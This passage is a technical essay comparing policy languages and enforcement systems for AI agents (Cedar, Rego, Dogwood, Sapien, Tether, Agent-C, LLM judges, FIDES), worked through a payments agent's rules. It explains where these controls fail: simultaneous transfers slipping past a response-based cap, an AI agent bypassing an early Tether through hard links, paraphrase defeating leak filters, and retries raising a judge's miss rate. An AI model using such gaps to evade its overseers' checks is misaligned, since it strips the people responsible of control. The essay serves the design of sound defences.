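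An undefined result, where the policy gives no answer, is also ambiguous. In a sample policy for Regorus, a Rego engine from Microsoft, the result is undefined when a user requests an action they don't have permission to take. Regorus can also evaluate Azure Policy, Microsoft's separate rule format for cloud resources, where undefined means that the resource complies and no rule applies to it.

Richer verdicts can also conflict. Suppose one rule sets `verdict` to "allow" for known suppliers and another sets it to "escalate" for transfers above $1,000. A $2,400 payment to a known supplier matches both, and OPA returns an error because `verdict` can have only one value. The policy author can order the rules with `else`, but then their order affects the result, which never happens in Cedar.

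### Tests instead of proofs

A Rego author has several ways to look for mistakes. The type checker can compare the policy with a supplied schema, and would reject `amount_usd` if the schema listed only `amount`. It does not check runtime requests against the schema, and it ignores some schema features, including lists of permitted values. The compiler's strict mode rejects unused variables and imports. In tests, the `with` keyword can replace the input, the clock or a network call with a chosen value, so a team can check how the policy behaves when the ledger is down.

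All of this covers mistakes the tools recognize and cases someone thought to try. Consider again the edit that exempted Marlow Print from the ceiling, now in Rego:

```
deny contains "transfer above $2,500" if {
  input.tool == "transfer_money"
  input.arguments.amount_usd > 2500
  input.arguments.payee != "Marlow Print"
}
```

A test with a $9,000 payment to another supplier still produces a denial. Regorus can report which lines of a policy the tests executed, but this test also executes the new line, so the coverage report would look complete. Cedar's solver found the exemption without anyone having to suspect it existed.

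As of late 2026, there appears to be no public tool that does the same for all of Rego. OPA's language guide doesn't describe one, and recent research on generating and repairing Rego policies relies on the ordinary tools. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a policy as correct if it compiles, satisfies the linter, and gives the expected results on tests that should succeed and tests that should fail. *RegoMender* (2026), which uses several AI agents to repair faulty policies, draws on past fixes from 2,847 GitHub repositories and validates policies through linting, compilation, tests and compliance checks.

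A solver could probably handle the deletion ban and the ceiling in Rego, since both reduce to simple comparisons. The hourly cap is harder because its formula would have to cover lists of any length, sums over them and date parsing. A policy that calls `http.send` also depends on what the other server returns. Someone could define a restricted part of Rego for a solver, but they would also have to show that the translation was correct, which is difficult even for Cedar. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in translating Cedar can silently undermine the guarantees, so Cedar's developers have to write and maintain a formal proof for each new analysis.

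Other languages are moving towards proofs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced formal verification for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google wants this because AI agents now write policies, and an agent may write one that fits the existing tests but fails on other requests.

### Choosing between them

Teleport, which sells access-control software, paid the security firm Doyensec to build a common set of tests for four policy engines, including Teleport's own. In Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, Rego fails 18 of 27 cases, while Cedar fails four and another six don't apply to it. Rego's failures include undefined values in deny rules, negation of undefined values, network functions and unauthorized overrides. Both languages fail the case requiring that an error not disable a deny rule.

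The totals mean little. Doyensec predicted five of Rego's failures and three of Cedar's instead of running the tests, and Teleport advises against using the results to compare languages. Rego also fails a speed test with 1,000 sets but passes it with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests a lot of noise. The failures involving undefined values are more convincing because they follow from OPA's documented behavior.

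People disagree about how readable Rego is. *Structured Decomposition* chose it partly so that nontechnical users could check the generated policies. CNCF's *OPA Joint Security Assessment* found that Rego takes real effort to learn and that even demonstrations showed it could confuse people. Cutler and colleagues, who built Cedar, found the Rego versions of their three sample applications hard to read. The `deny` rules for the payments agent look about as clear as their Cedar equivalents. But a reader who doesn't know how Rego treats undefined values will think the ceiling covers every transfer, and a reader of the Cedar version can make the same mistake if they don't know how Cedar treats errors.

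The best argument for Rego is that it works across many kinds of systems. A company that already uses it for Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers, or Terraform, which sets up cloud resources, can use the same skills and tools for agents. Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* lists reliance on a single official library, in Rust, among Cedar's limitations, though Styra created OPA and had an interest in the comparison.

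For the deletion ban and the ceiling, Cedar is the better choice if the company hasn't already invested in Rego. Both languages can state these rules, but only Cedar comes with a way to prove that an edit hasn't loosened them. The choice is harder for the hourly cap. Cedar's solver can prove that nobody has raised the $5,000 limit, but it can't check the host code that adds up the transfers, and the company has to rewrite that code for every new runtime. A Rego policy can include the addition and the one-hour window, so they move with it between runtimes, but the company has to rely on tests to catch mistakes such as collecting the amounts in curly brackets, which drops duplicates from the total.

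## Rules that depend on what the agent did earlier

Cedar and Rego don't remember earlier requests, so the host has to supply the history needed for the approval rule, the hourly cap and the duty to report failed transfers. Several newer languages let a policy refer directly to earlier events. The software enforcing the policy can enforce more kinds of rules if it can take actions as well as block them.

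### What blocking can achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Because such a monitor knows only the past, it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. These rules say that something never happens. Computer scientists call them safety properties, even when they have nothing to do with danger. For example, "the agent never sends email on a Sunday" is a safety property.

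A rule that something must eventually happen is a liveness property. No finite record of events can violate it, because the required event might still happen, so the monitor never reaches a step it should block.

The approval rule (rule 3) is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for action. It forbids any transfer without a matching approval in the past hour, and the host can enforce it by blocking the transfer. The hourly cap (rule 4) works the same way.

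The duty to report failed transfers within one day (rule 7) is a safety property because it has a deadline. Without one, it would be a liveness property. If a transfer fails at 15:10 on Friday and the agent has sent no report by 15:10 on Saturday, the agent has broken the rule, and a report on Sunday doesn't undo the violation. A monitor with a clock can therefore detect the violation, but it can't prevent it by blocking, because the agent breaks this rule by doing nothing.

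To prevent a missed deadline, a monitor must be able to take actions itself. In *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), Hublet, Basin and Krstić studied monitors that can cause some actions as well as suppress others. For the payments agent, such a monitor would send the report shortly before the day runs out. The host could do this with a timer and a message template, without involving the model.

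A monitor that can only block actions can enforce the related rule that the agent makes no new transfer while a failed one remains unreported. An agent with more transfers to make then has to report the failure first, but an agent with none can leave it unreported forever. Current research systems have the same limit. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) cites Schneider's result as a restriction on its own engine. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that if an attacker persuades an agent to stop working, the system has no forbidden call to block.

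### Dogwood and the logic beneath it

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language for agents that extends Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. As in Cedar, requests are denied by default, and a forbid overrides any permit. Dogwood adds a block marked `temporal`, whose conditions concern the agent's earlier actions. AgentCore supports Dogwood.

The conditions refer to recorded events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds. When the engine authorizes a call, it records a `request` event with the call's arguments. If the tool succeeds, a `response` event follows, with the arguments and the result. If the engine denies the call or the tool fails, the history gets an `error` event instead. A successful $1,500 transfer therefore leaves both a `request` event and a `response` event.

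The underlying notation is metric first-order temporal logic, which is used to write statements about a sequence of timestamped events. It is temporal because a formula is true or false at a particular point in the sequence and can refer to other points. It is metric because a formula can limit how far away in time those points are. It is first-order because it has variables for data, so a formula can require two events to have the same payee.

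Two operators do most of the work. Write *t*ᵢ for the time of event *i* and *d* for the length of the window:

- "formerly within *d*, φ" is true at event *i* if φ is true at some event *j* ≤ *i* with *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *d*.
- "φ since within *d* ψ" is true at event *i* if ψ is true at some event *j* ≤ *i* with *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *d*, and φ is true at every event after *j*, up to and including *i*.

In this notation, the approval rule for a payee *p* and an amount *a* is

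transfer(*p*, *a*) → formerly within 1 hour, approved(*p*, *a*)

and the reporting rule for a failed transfer *x* is

failed(*x*) → eventually within 24 hours, reported(*x*).

Dogwood cannot yet express the reporting rule, because the rule depends on future events and Dogwood's operators cover only past ones. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, among the plans for the language.

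InfoQ also lists four shorthands that Dogwood builds from this logic: `formerly`, `count_within` for the number of times something happened, `count_distinct_within` for the number of different values, and `sum_within` for a running total. AgentCore's documentation shows a longer form for counts and sums.

### Approval, the cap and reporting in Dogwood

Suppose the payments agent has a tool called `request_approval`, which puts a payment in front of a clerk and returns the clerk's answer. With the entity names simplified, the approval rule looks like this:

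```
// rule 3: matching approval within the past hour
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments",
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
    input.amount_usd: context.input.amount_usd,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The inner braces describe the event to look for. The event must concern the same gateway, and AWS requires the line that checks this in every temporal condition. The payee and amount in the clerk's approval must match those in the current request. The `output.approved` value comes from the tool's result, so the model can't supply it as an argument. When the agent proposes the $2,400 payment to Marlow Print at 15:10, the engine finds the clerk's approval from 14:48, so this rule permits the transfer.

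This statement is a permit, so it has no effect while statement A of the Cedar policy ("the payments agent may use any tool") remains. The policy author has to replace statement A with separate permits for the other tools, including `request_approval`. If the engine denied a call to `request_approval`, the history would contain an `error` event instead of the `response` that the condition above requires.

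The rule as written also lets the agent pay Marlow Print $2,400 again at 15:20 and at 15:40, on the strength of the same approval. The English version of rule 3 doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the author can use `since`:

```
when temporal {
  !Action::"transfer_money"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
    input.amount_usd: context.input.amount_usd
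  }
  since within 1h
  Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
    input.amount_usd: context.input.amount_usd,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Now the engine permits the payment only if no matching transfer has completed since the approval. The condition has to refer to completed transfers rather than requests. Because `since` includes the current event, a condition on requests would count the payment being checked, and the engine would deny every payment. As a side effect, two approvals in a row cover only one payment, because the first transfer comes after both.

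The hourly cap follows AWS's pattern for a cumulative budget:

```
// rule 4: at most $5,000 in any hour
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    sum usd for (usd: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 1h (
        Action::"transfer_money"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount_usd: usd
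        } && tp(t)
      )
    )
  ) == spent && spent > 5000
};
```

The engine adds up the amounts of all transfer requests in the past hour and compares the total with 5,000. The variable `t` stands for the time of each request, presumably so that two transfers of the same amount both count. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the total includes the current request. For the payment to Marlow Print, the engine again gets $5,400 and denies the transfer. The host no longer has to do this addition, and the length of the window is in the policy text.

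For rule 7, Dogwood can express the related rule that holds back new transfers:

```
// no new transfer while a failure is unreported
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) when temporal {
  !Action::"report_failure"::response{ eventResource: resource }
  since within 24h
  Action::"transfer_money"::error{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

This is a crude substitute. An `error` event can mean a denial as well as a failed transfer, so the agent would also have to report payments that the policy denied. The block also lifts after 24 hours, AgentCore's longest window, even if no one has been told about the failure.

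### Three transfers at once

AWS's announcement of Dogwood describes a case in which a spending cap fails. An agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at once, and all three arrive before any has settled. One version of the policy adds up requests, and the other adds up responses.

| Transfer | Requests so far, including this one | Verdict | Completed transfers plus this one | Verdict |
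|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $4,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $6,000 | deny | $2,000 | allow |

The version that adds up responses lets $6,000 through, because no transfer has completed when the engine checks the next one. The two policies differ by a single word, according to InfoQ. A reviewer who tested them with one transfer at a time could easily miss the difference.

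Changing `request` to `response` in the cap above would be worse still, because the payment being checked has no response yet and would be left out of the total. Three $2,000 transfers would then pass even if made one after another, with totals of $0, $2,000 and $4,000. A rule based on responses has to add the current amount separately.

Adding up requests can overstate how much the agent has spent. If the bank rejects a $2,500 transfer after the engine has authorized it, the amount still counts towards the cap for an hour. Most companies would probably accept that for a spending limit.

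A policy should generally count events that use up the agent's allowance at the request, and events that extend it, such as approvals, only at the response, because a clerk may refuse a request for approval. The single-use approval rule can't count transfers at the request, because the transfer being checked would then block itself. As a result, two identical payments that the agent sends together can both pass on one approval. The policy's author could instead count transfer requests and approvals for the same payee and amount over the past hour, and deny the payment if there are more requests than approvals.

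Adding up requests also works only if the engine records each request before it decides the next. Two copies of the engine with separate logs could each approve $4,000 without counting the other's approval. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) says that AgentCore handles one authorization at a time within a session, which avoids this problem, though each session has its own total.

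### Why the solver can't check temporal conditions

Dogwood translates each temporal condition into an extra field in Cedar's context. Before Cedar evaluates a request, the interpreter computes the field's value from the event history. For the hourly cap, Cedar might receive the equivalent of `cap_exceeded: true`, and it then applies the forbid rule like any other.

This arrangement keeps existing Cedar policies working, but it also limits what Cedar's analysis can detect. If a colleague changed the limit in the cap from 5000 to 50000, the solver would catch the change in the plain Cedar version. In the Dogwood version, the number is inside the temporal condition, and Cedar evaluates only a forbid that depends on one true-or-false field. That forbid is identical before and after the edit, so Cedar's analysis would miss the change.

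To compare the conditions themselves, a solver would have to cover every possible history instead of every possible request. A history can be any length, and the formulas contain variables for data and sums over many events. No procedure can decide every formula of ordinary first-order logic, and the same is true when temporal operators are added. Someone might find a restricted set of temporal conditions that a solver can handle. For now, according to InfoQ, a policy set with temporal conditions can no longer be formally analyzed, and AWS says that is why it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

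Raman cites both decidable comparison and a path to temporal policies as reasons NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell, but in Dogwood, at least, a temporal condition can't be compared decidably.

A company can limit the loss by keeping the deletion ban and the $2,500 ceiling in a separate Cedar file and running the solver on that file. Forbid statements override permit statements in Dogwood too, so no temporal statement elsewhere can permit what those two rules forbid.

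Temporal conditions are also easy to get wrong. AWS's tutorial on temporal policies presents seven for a private banking agent, and the code for at least two of them doesn't match the description. One is supposed to cap the total value of trades at $60,000, but it adds up a cost field from requests for market prices. Another is supposed to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the human advisor, but it is written as a permit with the exception "unless the advisor interacted in the past 15 minutes", so it grants permission only when the advisor has been out of contact for that long. The tutorial prints a table of expected verdicts next to each policy, and running those cases would have exposed the reversal.

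Checking a condition can take longer as the event log grows. The log also needs trustworthy timestamps and durable storage, and it must keep each customer's history separate. AWS says that Dogwood's reference interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for production. AWS has since added a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

### Listing the permitted sequences

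The conditions in a Dogwood policy must hold whatever the agent is working on. Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, uses a narrower policy written for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and lists the sequences of tool calls that could accomplish the task, and Sapien blocks everything else.

The policies are regular expressions, the notation programmers use to describe patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign between two calls means "or", and a star means "any number of times". A policy for "pay the Marlow Print invoice" might look like this:

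```
read_record@invoice .
transfer_money(payee="Marlow Print",
               amount_usd=PREDICATE(is_invoice_amount))
```

The agent must first read a record, and Sapien stores the result as `invoice`. The agent may then make one transfer to a fixed payee, and a short Python function checks the amount against the stored invoice. If the agent tries to pay before reading the record, pay someone else or pay an amount that fails the check, it gets a denial that includes the reason.

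Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each permitted call leads from one state to the next. It also tracks the stored data, because two runs can reach the same state with different invoices. If the agent's calls so far fit several readings of the policy, Sapien tracks all of them and drops each one when a later call contradicts it. For tasks whose details become known only during the run, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy can contain a gap that the policy-writing model fills after the agent fetches the list.

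Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two Gemini and two Claude models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. On the 97 short tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than agents without a policy. On 20 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

Sapien's security evaluation assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than planting malicious instructions and checking whether the model follows them. Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, while a list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The gap was wider on the full set of 212 Toolathlon attacks, which misuse tools that the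 task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a message or file, which rules about patterns of calls cannot check.

Checking a call takes less than a millisecond, unless the policy requires a language model to answer a question. Writing the policy takes 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon, where the average task lasted 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without it.

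Sapien is a poor fit for the company's seven rules, mainly because each policy covers a single task. A Python function could add up the transfers within one task, but the hourly cap has to cover transfers across all tasks. Sapien also works "without humans writing or auditing policies", which the paper presents as an advantage. That helps a user who wants an assistant to stick to the request, but an overseer who must answer for a fixed set of rules needs a policy that someone has read.

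Sapien's interface is also vulnerable to simultaneous transfers. One function checks a proposed call without changing anything, and another records the call after the result comes back. A runtime that checked several calls before recording any could let all of them through, as can happen with a cap that adds up responses.

### Following the data through the operating system

Dogwood and Sapien both rely on what a tool call states. If the agent has a command shell, the call may contain only the name of a script, and the script can read files and contact servers that don't appear in the call's arguments. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built largely at Google DeepMind, handles such agents by running each command in a copy of the file system and recording its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It holds back network traffic while it checks the command.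 If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system; otherwise it discards the copy.

Its memory consists of labels instead of a log. Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and so does the agent's own working context. In the paper's main example, `servers.csv` is Sensitive and `report.txt` is Public:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt` to an outside site, and Tether allows it.
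2. The agent copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but `report.txt` now becomes Sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the upload from step 1 with exactly the same command, and Tether denies it.

Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *T* for the label of the agent's context, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. Leaving out a few details, the state changes like this:

- reading *f* into the context: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*)
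- copying *f* to *g*: σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*)
- uploading *f*: allowed only if *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) is Public

Copying the file does not change *T*, because the model never sees the contents. If the agent displayed the file instead, *T* would become Sensitive, and Tether would deny every later upload to that site. The same short rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Sistla and colleagues argue that a policy over an event history, as in Dogwood, has to reconstruct the chain and can do so only for a fixed number of steps. A Dogwood policy could instead forbid all uploads after the agent has accessed the file, but that would also block harmless ones.

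Tether also recovers some of the assurance lost in Dogwood. Its policy language is part of Lean, in which Cedar's developers wrote their proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that no added rule can override a denial and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about their own 24-rule policy for action sequences of any length, for example that Secret data never reaches an outside server. These proofs aren't automatic in the way Cedar's analysis is, because a language model has to write them before Lean can check them. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a counterexample, and it may find neither.

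The proofs cover the abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", that Tether infers from system calls. If Tether infers the wrong action or misses one, a proof about the policy doesn't help. An AI agent that tried to bypass an early version of Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether didn't yet track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the success rate was zero.

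On two benchmarks for agents that work in Linux systems, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

Tether's figures look better than they would in ordinary use, for two reasons. "Within its scope" excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of a text, as well as runs with background processes and database queries, which Tether can't yet follow and can only block entirely. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy over several rounds by running it on the benchmarks' own recordings until it stopped blocking too many harmless runs, and a new policy for a new company wouldn't start out refined in this way.

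For the payments agent, labels work well for the rule against sending outside email after the agent accesses a confidential record (rule 5). They can't enforce the hourly cap, because Tether's policy language can compare labels and file names but can't add amounts or track time.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

The systems described so far check a call that the model has finished. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which can step in while the model is still producing the call. Its rules use words such as `Before` and `After`. The approval rule, without its time limit, would look roughly like this:

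```
before(
  transfer_money(payee=p, amount_usd=a), True,
  f:request_approval(payee=q, amount_usd=b),
  p == q && a == b && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

This means that before any transfer to *p* of amount *a*, the agent must have called `request_approval` with the same values and received the answer "approved". Agent-C translates the rule, the history and the proposed call into one formula and gives it to an SMT solver, the kind of program that Cedar's analysis also uses. The solver checks only whether one call, added to one history, satisfies the rules, which is a much smaller problem than the one it solves for Cedar.

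If a call breaks a rule and the model's weights are open, Agent-C discards the faulty part and has the model continue from where that part began. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has the model generate the whole call again.

In simulated retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised the share of runs that complied with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models have since been superseded. The 100% is nearly guaranteed, because Agent-C blocks every call its rules forbid. Task success also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also complied with the policy, so part of that gain comes from the enforcement. Still, the checks evidently didn't stop the agents from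 completing their tasks.

Agent-C comes closest of these systems to handling rule 7. An `After` rule can require a report after every failed transfer. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks whether the finished history satisfies all the rules. If a report is missing, it marks the session as ending in error. It doesn't send the report, but someone can find out that it is missing. The one-day deadline and the one-hour limit on approvals need extra work, because the history records the order of events but not their times. For the limit on approvals, a tool's developer would have to supply a function that looks up an approval's age.

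### Counters in the host

A company can also avoid temporal languages by having the host count the agent's earlier actions and include the result in the policy input, so the policy stays stateless. Strands, AWS's open-source framework for building agents, does this with call counters. The Cedar version of the hourly cap takes the same approach.

With this approach, Cedar policies can still be analyzed. Checking the rule also takes the same time after ten thousand calls as after ten, because the host passes in one number instead of a log.

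Counters work less well for approvals. The host would need to keep a separate count of unused approvals for every combination of payee and amount, or find the matching approval itself. Either way, most of the rule ends up in the host's code, and the policy only checks the result. Dogwood is the better choice here because matching an approval to a payment takes four lines that a reviewer can read.

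The choice is less clear for the hourly cap. Dogwood also fills in a context field before Cedar decides, so the two designs are almost the same at the moment of decision. They differ in where the total is defined. In Dogwood, the one-hour window and the word `request` are part of the policy. With a counter, the policy contains a name such as `transferred_past_hour_usd`, and the host's programmer decides what it means. If the company moves to a runtime whose host updates the counter only when the bank confirms a payment, three simultaneous $2,000 transfers will go through even though nobody has changed the policy.

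## Rules about meaning, sensitive data and human approval

A careful programmer can make the host count transfers correctly, but three of the payments agent's rules depend on facts that are harder to establish. Someone or something has to judge whether an email is misleading (rule 6), whether it might carry information from a confidential record (rule 5), and whether the clerk who clicked "approve" knew what they were approving (rule 3).

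### A judge's label and a formal rule

Suppose the agent wants to write to a customer, "Your refund has been paid." To find out whether that is misleading, the host can ask a judge, meaning a language model that assesses a text or a proposed action. It could also use a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to sort text into fixed categories. The check then runs like this:

1. The agent's model proposes `send_email`, and the host stops at the interception point.
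2. The host sends the judge the draft and the customer's payment records, and asks whether the draft would mislead the customer.
3. The judge answers yes or no, and the host puts the answer into the policy input as `judged_misleading`.
4. The engine applies a rule to that field.

In Cedar, the rule could be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) unless {
  context has judged_misleading && !context.judged_misleading
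};
```

If the judge times out and the field is missing, Cedar denies the email. The judge needs the payment records because the sentence about the refund is misleading unless the refund went through. With only the draft, it can assess little more than tone.

The engine applies this rule perfectly, but the whole check is only as reliable as the judge's answer. Here is an illustration with invented figures. The agent drafts 1,000 customer emails a month, of which 20 are misleading. The judge misses 10% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

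- misleading emails sent: 20 × 0.10 = 2
- misleading emails blocked: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- honest emails blocked: 980 × 0.02 ≈ 20

More than half of the blocked emails are honest, and two misleading ones go out with "allow" in the decision log. Retries make it more likely that a misleading email gets through. If the agent rewords the email after each denial, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The host should therefore limit the number of attempts.

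Real error rates are hard to estimate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents auto mode as a safer way to skip permission prompts. According to gu-log (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It had far fewer false alarms but more misses than the first stage alone, which wrongly blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%. The full system's 17% represents only nine cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

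Other tests of auto mode gave very different results. It missed about 8% of the attacks in the comparison with Tether. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of routine operations jobs, such as restarting services, with requests that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in that test (115 of 142), although another Claude model supplied most of the "correct" answers. The error rate evidently depends on the test cases as much as on the judge. None of these tests involved emails to customers, so the company would have to check a sample of its own emails.

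Given these error rates, a permit statement that depends on the judge is riskier than a forbid statement that does. If the judge wrongly clears an email under the forbid statement above, the email still goes through only if the other rules permit it. A wrong answer in a permit statement could authorize something that no other rule allows. Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien's model-based checks so that they can only narrow what a policy permits. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about specific values, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. It receives only those values instead of the agent's whole history, so it is less exposed to planted instructions.

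### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, let an administrator write a constraint in plain English. A language model then decides whether each tool call complies with it. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the system evaluates the constraint as written and doesn't translate it into a policy language.

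The check runs after the agent's model replies, when a gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent. The judge receives the proposed tool calls along with the user's request, the conversation so far, the constraints and the descriptions of the available tools. It checks whether each call matches what the user asked for and complies with the constraints, then returns `ALLOW` or `DENY` with a written reason. If the judge denies a call, the agent receives a denial message in place of the call. Administrators can switch off the check against the user's request.

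*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent has one constraint, that it may send quarterly results only to company addresses before the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

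The judge doesn't look anything up. Google recommends putting facts that a constraint depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, into the agent's system instructions. If the agent tells a customer that a refund has been paid and nothing in the conversation contradicts it, the judge can't detect that the bank rejected the payment.

The word "misleading" in rule 6 would also cause trouble because it is subjective. Google Cloud's *Best practices* warns that the judge handles subjective words such as "reasonable" and "expensive" badly and does better with specific limits. The company could instead write, "Disallow any email stating that a payment was made unless a `transfer_money` result in this conversation shows it." This is much easier to judge, but it covers only one way of misleading a customer.

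Google's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the judge. Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and it recommends a trial in "dry run" mode first. This mode, described in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, logs each verdict and its reason but blocks nothing. A company could use it to measure the error rate on its own traffic by checking a sample of verdicts by hand. The system doesn't evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, so an agent has to call its model without streaming.

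Several of Google's sample constraints are simple limits, such as accepting refunds only up to $80. Cedar can check these limits without a model and without error. Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples* recommends exact rules for precise, repeatable checks and a judge for checks of intent, topic or tone. By that standard, the payments agent's deletion ban and spending limits belong in a formal policy, and only the rule against misleading email needs a judge.

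### Following one confidential record

The rule against outside email doesn't need a judge if the data itself is labeled. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces this approach, called information-flow control, to work by Denning in 1976. Tether's file labels are one form of it. Tools and recipients can also have clearances, and the host then refuses calls that would send data to any that lack the clearance to receive it. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels tool results and the model's context instead.

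In one version of FIDES's labels, a label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of recipients, the agent may send the data only if

*R* ⊆ *S*

so every recipient must be a permitted reader. Suppose Marlow Print asks why its payment is late, and the agent looks at the supplier's credit file, which is marked "staff only":

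| Step | Who may read what the agent has seen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails Marlow Print to say it is looking into the delay | anyone | allow |
| The agent reads the credit file | staff | allow |
| The agent emails a colleague about the file | staff | allow |
| The agent emails Marlow Print an answer | staff | deny |

Reading the file changes the label on the agent's whole context from "anyone" to "staff". Marlow Print isn't on the staff, so the host refuses the last email without looking at its text. It would do so even if the email said only that the office is closed on Monday. The host can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, so it gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything the model has seen.

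The policy for this is short. If the host passes the permitted readers and the recipients as sets, Cedar can compare them with `context.readers.containsAll(context.recipients)`.

Even correct labels don't stop every leak. Suppose the agent offers early payment only to suppliers with a clean credit file. A supplier that gets no offer learns something about its file, although no text from the file has left the company. FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues decided that blocking it would be too restrictive, because the agent could then make almost no outward calls after reading anything secret. Rule 5 bans email in that situation but not transfers, so a payment could still reveal something.

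FIDES can avoid restricting the agent's whole context. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, so the agent could forward the credit file to a colleague and still reply to Marlow Print. If the agent needs a fact from the file, a second model with no tools can read the file and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can treat that answer more leniently than free text, because the fixed format limits what it can reveal. The company would have to decide whether an agent that has handled only the variable counts as having "read" the record under rule 5.

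With its checks on, FIDES stopped every planted-instruction attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent with label checks: on average, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, though both models are now old.

### Where labels get lost

Some systems try to avoid blanket labels by checking whether sensitive text appears in an outgoing message, but paraphrasing easily defeats this check. If the credit file says "two missed payments, limit cut to $10,000", the agent might write, "We're being a little careful with your account at the moment." The two texts share no significant words, so a filter that searches for phrases from the file finds no match.

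*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes two more ways to lose track of data. The data can influence a decision without appearing in the result, as with the early-payment offers. It can also pass through the agent's long-term memory. For example, the agent might save a note about Marlow Print's credit on Monday and load it in a new session on Thursday. If the memory doesn't store the label with the note, the new session treats the note as harmless.

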